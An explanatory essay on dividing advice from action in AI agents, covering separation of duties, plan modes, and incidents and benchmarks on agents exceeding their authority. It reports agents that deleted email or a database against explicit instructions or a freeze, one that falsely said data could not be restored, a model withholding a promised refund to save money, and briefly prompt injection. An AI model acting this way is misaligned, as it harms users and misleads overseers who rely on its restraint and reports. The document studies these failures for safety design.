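# Should one AI agent both advise and act?

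## The question, the terms and the ways to divide the roles

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. Many agents now advise by answering questions, making recommendations and drawing up plans, and also act by sending messages, editing files, spending money and deleting records. Whether one agent should do both is a design question. Banks and software companies faced a version of it with their own staff long before they had agents.

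Suppose an online shop's support staff use an AI assistant. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked, and an employee asks the assistant whether the customer is due a refund. The assistant looks up the order, reads the customer's email and the returns policy, and answers yes. This is its advisory role, the part of an agent's work that only informs, by answering, recommending or planning. The assistant can also send the $40 through the shop's payment system. That would be a state-changing action, which is anything an agent does that alters something outside the conversation, such as a file, a payment, a message or a database. A unified agent does both in one session with one set of permissions. A divided agent assigns advice and action to different modes, sessions, components or credentials.

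Suppose the employee wanted only an opinion and the assistant issued the refund anyway. This is role leakage, which happens when a role meant only to advise takes a state-changing action or causes one indirectly. For example, if the shop runs a second program that pays whatever the assistant recommends, a mistaken "yes" causes a payment even though the assistant never touched the payment system.

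### Why "read-only" is hard to pin down

Limiting the adviser to reading is an obvious remedy, but a read-only adviser can still leak data. Suppose the assistant checks the courier's tracking page. To fetch it, the assistant sends a request to a server outside the shop, and the address in that request can contain anything, including the customer's name and order history. The request can therefore expose customer data without changing the shop's records.

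*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software built at Amazon for running agents. The software grades each kind of effect by how far it can be undone. The first grade covers effects that change nothing, and the second covers those the software can fully reverse, such as an edit to a file whose old contents it saved. In the third, the software can restore the agent's own state, but the outside world may already have seen the result. The fourth covers irreversible effects, including payments and web requests. L3M still lets an agent fetch pages without review if a human has named the permitted hosts in advance. Its designers concede that an approved destination "does not make every disclosure to it acceptable".

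A read-only adviser often lacks what computer security calls confinement. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines confinement as allowing a borrowed program to have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. An assistant that reads customer records and also browses the web is not confined, even if it can't edit the records. Meta's 2025 design rule for agents, *Agents Rule of Two*, accordingly treats "change state or communicate externally" as a single property.

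Replies are ambiguous in a different way. A draft on the employee's screen is advice, but sending it to the customer is a change, because she then has a written promise of $40 that the shop has to deal with.

Labelling tools as read-only helps only a little. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools, and since March 2025 its tool descriptions have had a field for this label. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that the label is a hint. A dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Even an accurate label doesn't capture the full risk, which also depends on the other tools in the session. For example, searching a mailbox is riskier if the agent can also send what it finds.

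### Four places to divide

The shop can put the line between advice and action in four places. They differ mainly in what stops the assistant from crossing it.

The weakest way to divide the roles is with an instruction. The shop writes "only suggest refunds, never issue them" into the text that the model receives before every conversation. The payment tool stays connected, so only the model's compliance keeps the assistant from using it. That may be enough most of the time, but it gives no protection when the model misreads a request or follows a stranger's instructions instead of the shop's.

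A mode within the session is somewhat stronger. A well-known example is plan mode in coding agents, where the agent should read and plan but change nothing until the user approves. How well the mode is enforced depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and permission checks. One harness may block every call to the payment tool while the mode is on. Another may only add a sentence to the model's instructions, which makes the mode just an instruction that the user can switch on and off. Users also have to turn the mode on, and about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, according to Model Context Protocol. When the mode ends, the assistant keeps everything it has read so far, including the customer's email.

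The shop can keep that email from the acting model by using two sessions. The first assesses the claim. The second starts with an empty context window (the text a model can read) and receives only the conclusion. The hand-over is the point at which advice, usually a plan, passes to whoever carries it out, and here the harness must let nothing else through. Meta applies its rule session by session because a new session starts with a fresh context. But a fresh session limits only what the acting model has read, so if both sessions log in to the payment system with the same account, the advising model can still make payments.

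The strongest division gives the power to act to a separate component with its own credentials. The assessing assistant has no key to the payment system and a different program does, so the payment system rejects any payment the assistant attempts. In L3M the keys are capability tokens, unforgeable values in the code that each carry one permission and its limits, and the software offers a model only the tools for which it has a token. Eisenach and colleagues write that text the model reads "can change what the model asks for but not what it may do". *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for agents that plan first and act later. The planner may need no tools, and the executor gets only the tool for the current step. While the executor is adding up a total, for example, it has a calculator but cannot send email.

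Credentials also have limits. L3M will not stop a human from granting one agent access to both a project's private source code and every host on the internet. An adviser without a key can still act through someone who has one. If the paying component approves every request it receives, the shop has self-approval, in which the roles are formally separate but the proposer in effect approves its own request.

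### Separation of duties and least privilege

Self-approval defeats separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both propose and complete a sensitive operation. Saltzer and Schroeder gave computing an early form of this rule, which they called separation of privilege. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and a system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

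Requiring two keys protects a single act, but fraud in a business tends to involve several. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson described military security as chiefly about who may read a secret, whereas a business worries more about who may alter its books, and how. They proposed that staff should change important data only through approved procedures, and that a business should split an operation among several people. In a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods and a third authorises payment. Someone who invents a purchase then needs accomplices, because the other records won't match. Clark and Wilson applied the same rule to the procedures themselves, so whoever certifies one may not also run it.

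Duties can be separated dynamically as well as by a fixed division of staff. Under dynamic separation, a person's permissions depend on what that person has already done. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, gave a commercial example. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. In the shop, a dynamic rule would let any assistant assess or pay refunds, as long as none paid a refund it had assessed itself.

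The rule has an official wording in control AC-5 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the United States' standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation must identify and document the duties of individuals that need separating, and define access permissions to match. The stated aim is to "reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For example, the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit.

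The phrase "without collusion" is awkward to apply to agents. Unlike two employees, who have to conspire, two copies of one model may make the same mistake without conspiring if they are given the same misleading email. A second agent is therefore not automatically the second party that AC-5 requires. For this reason, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an automated checker use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner's. NIST has proposed AI supplements to its catalogue, with separate ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

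People often confuse separation of duties with least privilege, which is control AC-6 in the same catalogue. Least privilege limits users, and the processes acting for them, to the access their tasks require, while separation of duties limits which powers one party may have together. An assistant that handles only refunds, and can only read orders and pay customers, satisfies least privilege without separation of duties, because it both judges and pays every claim. In practice, separation of duties won't hold for long without least privilege. If a shop splits assessment and payment between two programs but gives both the administrator's password, either program can do the other's work.

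### The case for dividing and the case for one agent

The most obvious reason to divide the roles is to catch errors. If the assistant misreads the returns policy but only gives advice, the employee has a chance to notice the mistake before any money goes out. How much this helps depends on how carefully the employee checks the advice.

Security researchers stress the risk of attack as the reason to divide the roles. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads to try to make it follow their instructions. For example, the kettle email might include an instruction to refund $4,000. Meta calls this "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Dividing the roles can keep the model that reads the email from also issuing the refund, but it doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

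The third reason is conflict of interest, and tests involving refunds provide some evidence for it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs simulated vending-machine businesses in which a model handles both the customers and the money. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model in one such test was told to maximise its bank balance after a simulated year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to send it because "every dollar matters", according to reasoning quoted by Inc. In a later round, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in total across six runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

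These totals are suggestive but weak evidence for dividing the roles, because they compare two models rather than two designs and don't show how much the customers were owed. The instruction to maximise the balance probably had a large effect on the totals. A separate assessor with the same instruction might have given customers just as little, so a shop that divides the roles for this reason has to give the assessor a different goal as well as a different login.

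The first argument against dividing the roles is that the agent that acts can lose context. A customer might mention, halfway through a long exchange, that a replacement kettle is already on its way. An executor that receives only "refund $40" would not see that message, whereas a unified agent would have it when issuing the refund. Del Rosario and colleagues, who favour dividing the roles, concede that a fixed plan becomes a liability when it is flawed and the system has no way to revise it. They add that the extra components may be unnecessary for a simple chatbot answering one-off customer queries.

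Each hand-over to a person also takes some of that person's time and effort, and Eisenach and colleagues point out that human attention, unlike the model and the code, does not scale. This leads to the objection that seems hardest to answer, which is that human approval can create false security. An employee who approves sixty refunds a day may stop reading them by the tenth, and the shop will then trust a check that nobody performs. Meta acknowledges that its own rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning, and that following the rule does not sufficiently protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

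Several sources argue for dividing the roles today, though Meta does so only conditionally. Its rule is that an agent should not read untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change state or communicate externally all in one session, unless a human or another reliable check supervises it. The refund assistant does all three, but a unified agent that reads only trusted material may act alone under the same rule. Eisenach and colleagues go further, holding that no party able to author an effect should also authorise it. Del Rosario and colleagues favour separating the planner from the executor for complex work with many steps.

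The opposing view comes mostly from people building products, who object to the friction more than to the principle. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing, which means running the agent in an enclosed environment where it can do limited damage. Oso, a software vendor, argues that rigid use of Meta's rule can restrict an agent so much that it makes a poor product. Sandboxing suits a coding agent that might wreck a folder. It helps less with the kettle refund, because a refund has to take effect outside the sandbox. The nearest equivalent there is a cap on what the assistant may pay without asking.

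## Agents asked only for advice: two incidents and what benchmarks measure

The refund assistant is an invented example, but in two real cases in early 2026, people asked an agent for advice and it took an action they had not wanted. One agent deleted email. The other posted a technical answer without permission, and an employee who followed it exposed company data.

### An inbox agent told to wait

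Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, open-source agent software that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. She asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (her posts on X, reproduced in Willison, 2026), but it started deleting emails anyway.

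A screenshot Yue posted shows the agent running a command to trash all mail older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Over three minutes she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then twice told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

Accounts differ on how much mail she lost. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempted deletion. The command in the screenshot excluded recent mail and anything on the keep list, so it seems unlikely that she lost the whole inbox.

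Goldman reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she wrote that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. This is her own diagnosis, not the result of an investigation, but later experiments make it credible.

### How compaction drops a prohibition

A long session eventually fills an agent's fixed-size context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the full history and lets the agent continue from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction usually starts when the window is 90% to 95% full.

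The summary has to keep the task going, so it focuses on the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. Yue's instruction included a goal, to sort the inbox, and a condition, to wait for her. A summary can omit the condition and still seem complete.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the case as an experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, a mailbox with tools to list, read and delete messages. The user asked it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. The harness compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A scripted user then sent a message such as "continue", which authorised no deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them. In one of those 30, the summary had changed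 the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam email.

The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30 sessions. It was missing in 75 of the 100 sessions overall, but in 47 of those 75 the agent deleted nothing. It helped when the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, but the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions, perhaps because many of the summaries now presented deletion as the task.

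The model in this experiment is well behind the best current ones, but stronger models lose prohibitions too. Salle and colleagues tested several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming and research tasks. In one benchmark, agents have to rebuild an existing program while following three rules against cheating. On average, the first compaction left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what not to touch were lost in compaction around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

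Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can recover. It can reread its files to find out what it has built and what remains to be done. But a rule such as "don't delete anything yet" often exists only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it once a summary omits it. For the two models with the largest context windows, earlier and more frequent compaction hardly changed the task scores, so a benchmark that grades only the finished work would not detect the loss of such rules. Yue's weeks of testing would not have revealed it either, because by her account compaction began only with the larger inbox.

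Better summaries are one remedy. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that stores the user's constraints separately and appends them to the summary. It retained more than 90% of them, while the ordinary methods in the same tests retained 17% on average. But the agent still has to obey the constraints it reads. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it, the mail service would have blocked the deletions regardless of what the summary contained. She would then have had to delete the mail herself, or approve a list and hand it to a second program with permission to delete.

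She could also have kept a single agent with a harness that required her to confirm each batch of deletions. That check would not have depended on the model's memory either. She would have had to confirm a few batches, and the check would have worked only if she read the lists of what would be deleted.

### Wrong advice that an employee followed

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The answer was meant for the engineer alone, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking. The advice was wrong, and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, other employees could see company and user data they weren't authorised to view. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

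The Information first reported the incident, drawing on internal messages and an incident report. Meta confirmed it but played down the agent's part. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) quotes Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton as saying that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". According to Clayton, the employee knew that the answer came from a bot, and further checks by the engineer who acted on it would have prevented the incident. Clayton also said that no user data was mishandled. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

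The response was more than advice, however, because posting on a forum is a state-changing action. It exposed the analysis to people outside the conversation before the engineer who requested it could review it. The engineer might have noticed the error or decided not to share the analysis. Allowing the agent to read the forum but not post on it would have preserved the engineer's chance to review the analysis first.

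The employee made the change that exposed the data, and the agent contributed only the wrong advice. This is the indirect form of role leakage, and restricting the agent's tools offers limited protection against it. An agent that could not post would still have given the engineer the wrong answer, and the engineer might have copied it to the forum. Catching the error at that point requires checking the change itself, no matter who suggested it, for example through a colleague's review.

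An organisation can also be legally responsible for advice its software gives. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable because its website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

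### What users report

Two incidents can't show how common the problem is. In the Microsoft Research study *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they found 4,367 posts describing an agent that had handled a task in a way the user did not expect. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories, a scheme they named MANDATE.

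The category closest to role leakage is "role boundary violation", in which an agent acts outside the role it was given. In one case, a user wanted recommendations about a document, and the agent began rewriting sections of it. This category contains 52 of the 6,623 failures, or 0.8%. "Under-escalation", in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, contains 276 failures. "Over-escalation", in which an agent asked when it should have proceeded, contains 81.

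The figures are shares of the failures that people chose to describe, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. They therefore don't show that agents rarely leave an advisory role, or that agents ask too little about three times as often as they ask too much. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating events, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models at home. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified, because the researchers had tuned it to avoid false alarms.

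The ordinary meanings of the categories also overlap. Yue's agent left its advisory role, but it also disobeyed an explicit instruction and took a consequential step without asking. A reader could reasonably classify the case as "instruction violation", which has 863 entries. The count of 52 is therefore probably too low, even for the failures in these posts.

To test whether the Reddit ranking reflected prevalence, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who use agents often. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. The ranking based on their answers had almost no correlation with the Reddit ranking (0.03). Participants' memory was also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure that fitted the definition when asked to recall one before seeing any scenarios.

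Participants in the survey gave over-escalation an average severity of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, among the lowest of all the categories. They considered under-escalation more serious and also hard to notice. This only somewhat weakens the complaint that confirmations are a serious burden, because participants judged a scenario about unnecessary questions, whereas a person who uses an agent all day may face dozens of them.

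Participants also described how they would respond to each failure. Instructions are the weakest of the four ways to divide the roles, but changing them was the most common longer-term remedy, at 36% of responses from people who had experienced the failure. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Those who had experienced one may know that new instructions work well enough for everyday tasks, or they may prefer instructions because a sentence is quicker to write than a permission rule. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

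### Restraint when nothing blocks the agent

Estimating how often agents overstep requires counting tasks as well as failures. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides both counts for AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 simulated tasks. The researchers built one task from each of 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

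Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list, hidden from the agent, of actions the user has not authorised. In one task, which resembles the Meta incident, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post. In one run, the agent found the correct fix but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The benchmark counts that run as both a completed task and a breach of authorisation.

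Zhang and colleagues deliberately left unauthorised actions possible, because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to. An agent that should only suggest deletions, for example, still has a working delete tool. The researchers also checked that an agent could complete every task without exceeding its permissions, and they provided a simulated user who answers questions. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents respect those limits when nothing enforces them. A product with permission checks would block some of the same actions, so the results indicate how much those checks would have to stop.

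The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for the Chinese model GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within bounds.

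The benchmark's tasks probably provoke more overstepping than ordinary work does. Every task derives from a known failure and contains some pressure to repeat it, and 118 of the 286 include malicious text from a third party. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The 19.2% also covers all kinds of overstepping, including by agents that had permission to act but did too much, so it is not a rate of role leakage. However, the judges looked only for actions on each task's list, so they may have missed other overstepping.

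More reasoning did not reliably reduce overstepping. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. For individual pairings of model and harness, the change ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6, and none was statistically significant. The harness affected how often some models overstepped. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third, Anthropic's.

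In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the pressure came from a malicious injection and in 23.5% when it was benign. Benign pressure might be a vague instruction, a permitted route that takes more steps than a shortcut, or a person without authority who calls something urgent. The usual security argument for separating advice from action is that it protects against prompt injection, but a design that only keeps hostile text away from the acting model would leave these benign pressures in place.

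Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. They describe it as an association, because a model that is cautious enough to ask may also be more cautious in general. The simulated user answered whenever the agent asked and had instructions to refuse anything unauthorised, while a real user may be busy or may approve a request without reading it.

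This is still the most encouraging result in the benchmark for a unified agent. It suggests that a single agent might avoid some breaches by asking at the right moment, without any division of roles. But agents asked before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3%. A designer who wants the agent to ask every time has to build that step into the harness.

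The benchmark is less informative about failures like Yue's. Each run had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns, which leaves little time for a session to grow long. One of the pressures involves a large volume of material that can obscure an early instruction, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't represent long-running work.

### Reading more than the task needs

An agent can exceed its authority without changing anything. Suppose a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and provides the necessary contact details. The agent looks up the customer's private sales records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. It has still acted only as an adviser, but it has read material the task did not call for. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, use this example to introduce what they call authorisation drift, in which an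 agent expands its own access while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker involved.

Cao and colleagues' benchmark has 648 tasks. In each, the agent can finish the job by a permitted route that takes more work, or by a shortcut it isn't authorised to use. They tested 13 models and recorded 25,207 runs. The most capable models, which completed over 90% of the tasks, exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of their runs. Most of these breaches were unauthorised reading, typically early in the task while the agent was gathering context. Agents also used tools without permission, went beyond the request, or carried on after they should have stopped, and these breaches tended to come later.

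The shortcuts were usually avoidable. For 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one run by some model completed the task without drifting. The weaker models drifted less, but mainly because they did less. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% of its runs, but it completed only 27% of its tasks. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, completion rates and breaches showed no correlation, probably because it compared only four models and three of them completed about 95% of the tasks, so capability varied little.

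Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and do not offer its rates as estimates for ordinary use. They accepted a task only if trial runs showed that models would take its shortcuts. A person checked 20 of the finished tasks and found that the permitted route was workable in only 14, so some of the drift may come from tasks that were hard to finish properly. The models tested are also older than those in AuthorizationBench.

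The researchers also tested four of the models with one component planning and another executing. Drift fell for three models and rose for the fourth. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, drift fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of drift-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the apparent gains in safety largely reflect lost capability, since an agent that attempts little has few chances to overstep. The experiment is not a fair test of every division, because separating the planner from the executor does not by itself remove access to the forbidden data.

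These results show that separating an adviser from an agent that can make changes would not by itself prevent the most common breach in the benchmark, because a read-only adviser could commit it as easily as an agent with full permissions. Preventing it requires limiting what the adviser may read. This is a matter of least privilege, and it applies whether one agent does both jobs or the roles are divided.

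### Questions treated as requests

In the simplest form of the problem, a user asks a question and the agent makes a change. Neither of these benchmarks isolates this case, but *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) does so for coding agents. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had a language model continue it in the role of the programmer. In one set of tests, the simulated programmer asked only "how" or "why" questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change. Lim and Neo then counted the sessions in which the agent edited, created or deleted files anyway.

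The Chinese model Kimi K3 did so in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated programmer asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a way of handling errors and whether an alternative would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files, making one change that nobody had mentioned. When asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that the idea was fully feasible and that it had already implemented it.

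Some of these edits were trivial. A person who reviewed ten of the sessions without seeing the automated verdicts disagreed with three of them. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, not the program's behaviour. Lim and Neo kept the stricter count because their definition covers any edit to a file. For a reader who cares only about working code, the figures are upper estimates, but the review was too small to show how much lower they would be.

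People can also disagree about what users mean by these questions. A programmer who asks "why is this slow?" often wants the agent to make it faster. In one session, Kimi K3 reasoned that the user had asked a question but might want a solution, and it edited the file. A user who wanted the fix would have found this helpful, and an agent that stopped to ask each time would have annoyed them.

The sessions' history probably made the ambiguity worse. Lim and Neo chose sessions in which a coding agent had written all the code, so requests for changes had been normal up to the cut. The model then had to infer from the wording of a single message that the user now wanted only advice. A unified agent has no other sign of that switch unless the user states it explicitly or the harness provides a setting for it.

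## Plan modes in coding agents: two roles in one session

Many coding agents now provide such a setting as plan mode. Both roles stay in one session with one model, so the user doesn't have to explain the task twice. But products differ in whether the harness enforces the mode.

### How plan modes spread

Anthropic added plan mode to Claude Code, its coding agent, in June 2025. Sawers (2025), in *From vibe coding to vibe planning*, describes it as a buffer between thinking about a change and making it, and puts it at the start of a wider move towards read-only modes.

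An accident the following month showed why people wanted one. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds apps from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system, and despite instructions to wait for human approval. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

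Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for undoing changes, and work on "a planning/chat-only mode so you can strategize without risking your codebase". The separate databases were probably a more important remedy for this accident than the planning mode. According to Sawers, Replit's apps had until then used one database for both purposes, so an agent doing ordinary development work could reach customer data. A planning mode would have protected Lemkin only while it was on, and he would have had to turn it off when he wanted the agent to build something.

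Other companies soon added plan modes. The coding assistant Continue launched one that July as a middle setting between a chat with no tools and an agent with all of them. Conductor, an app for running coding agents, followed in August with a mode that "tells the AI to make a plan before editing files" (Conductor, *Plan Mode*, 2025). In January 2026, GitHub added one to Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, and called it one of users' most requested features (GitHub, 2026).

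### Claude Code's plan mode step by step

Suppose a programmer at the online shop wants the refund page to record why each customer returned an item. She presses Shift+Tab until the screen shows plan mode, or types "/plan" in front of her request. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes this procedure as of late 2026. In December 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher examined an earlier version in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* and found that the agent could also enter the mode by itself, using a tool that has the same effect as pressing the keys.

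When plan mode starts, the harness adds text to the model's context. In the version Ronacher read, this text forbade the model from changing anything except the plan file. It also suggested that the model first study the request and the code, then design an approach, check it against what the user wants, and write the plan.

Claude next reads the relevant files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, to find every place where the shop's code issues a refund. It can pass some of this research to a subagent, a second agent it starts for a particular subtask. Anthropic gives the planning subagent its own context window and only read-only tools.

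The plan is an ordinary text file, which Claude writes to its own folder. When the file is ready, Claude calls a tool that ends the planning, and the harness shows the plan to the programmer. She can edit it in a text editor before she decides. She has three main choices. She can approve the plan and let Claude work in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions in her place. She can approve it but check each edit herself. Or she can keep planning and tell Claude what to change.

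Once she approves, plan mode ends and Claude starts editing. This hand-over does unusually little to separate planning from acting, because the model that wrote the plan also carries it out with its context intact, including any misleading comment or planted instruction it has read. An optional setting lets users clear the planning context when they approve the plan.

Approving a plan also switches the whole session to a different permission mode. In auto mode, Claude can edit most files in the project folder without asking, and the harness has no rule limiting that permission to the files listed in the plan. How well approval protects users therefore depends on whether they reject bad plans and whether agents follow good ones.

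### Reminders or a barrier

Ronacher had expected plan mode to make the agent's tools read-only. He found that the tools for writing files were still available, and that Claude apparently used its normal editing tool on the plan file. The model received recurring reminders that it was in read-only mode, and he saw "no other enforcement from what I can tell". By this account, plan mode in December 2025 consisted of instructions to the model and an approval screen.

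Anthropic's documentation of late 2026 describes a stronger restriction, under which edits "stay blocked until you approve the plan". A block in the harness works even if the model doesn't follow the reminder or misinterprets the request. Soldani (2026) calls an instruction in a project file "a preference" and a permission rule "a control". He treats this as the main distinction for users of the product in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, which he checked against the documentation of 12 November 2026.

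The two accounts may both be accurate, even if Anthropic didn't replace the reminders with a barrier during 2026. Ronacher writes that he habitually gives the agent all permissions, and the documentation now exempts sessions of roughly that kind from the block. He examined the prompts and tools but doesn't report testing whether a forbidden edit would go through. His post is good evidence of what the model received, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary user's harness would have blocked.

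The exemption concerns a mode called bypass permissions, in which Claude Code runs nearly every action without asking. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments such as containers. If the user starts a session with this mode available, Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks, even if the user never switches the bypass on. Claude still receives the instruction to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit or a shell command anyway, the action runs immediately, except in a few cases such as deleting the user's home directory. The earlier setting overrides plan mode, though a user might reasonably assume the reverse.

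The second exception, which more people are likely to encounter, is for shell commands. These can also delete or overwrite files, so blocking only the editing tools doesn't prevent every change. Without auto mode, the user has to approve any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only ones. When auto mode is available, the classifier by default reviews commands during planning, and those it approves run without a prompt. It looks for actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar systems or appear to follow hostile text, rather than for changes in general, so it could approve a change that looks harmless.

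Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates*, reports that until a fix was released on 16 July 2026, a bug let plan mode run commands such as "rm", which deletes files, without a permission prompt. For the next few versions, most users had to approve every command outside the read-only list. From version 2.1.218, the classifier could again approve these commands. The stricter rule is easier to explain, but it interrupts an agent that tries to run a test or query a tool during its research, and Anthropic evidently preferred fewer interruptions.

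xAI, which makes the Grok models, draws the line differently in its own coding agent. According to xAI's *Plan mode*, the harness rejects every edit except to the session's plan file until the user approves. The user still gets the plan to review in the setting that otherwise approves everything. A person who normally lets the agent run freely can therefore still ask for a plan and get a pause, which Claude Code does not guarantee to users who have made the bypass available.

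### What users report when the mode fails

Users of several products have reported edits they had not approved. Most of the detailed reports come from the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, where staff often reply and sometimes confirm the fault. The reports point to three causes, each needing a different remedy.

In December 2025, a user selected plan mode in Cursor with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and asked for a change. The agent edited several files and essentially finished the job before showing the user a plan. In the thread *Plan mode allows editing files still*, Cursor's staff called this a serious issue and advised switching to a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, since plan mode worked more reliably with those. The user confirmed that this helped. If switching models affects whether the limit on editing holds, the limit probably depends on the model following instructions.

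Later reports showed the same fault in other companies' models. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, from early 2026, a user of Cursor's own Composer model asked it to revise the plan, and it changed the code instead. Staff replied that they had seen similar reports across models. They suggested wording requests as updates to the plan and starting a new chat, because the model is more likely to stop following the read-only constraint in long threads. Neither workaround helped this user, and staff then conceded that plan mode "doesn't reliably follow its read-only limits". In March, Pineiro's *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode* reported the same failure with Claude Opus 4.6. Staff called it a known issue and later announced a fix.

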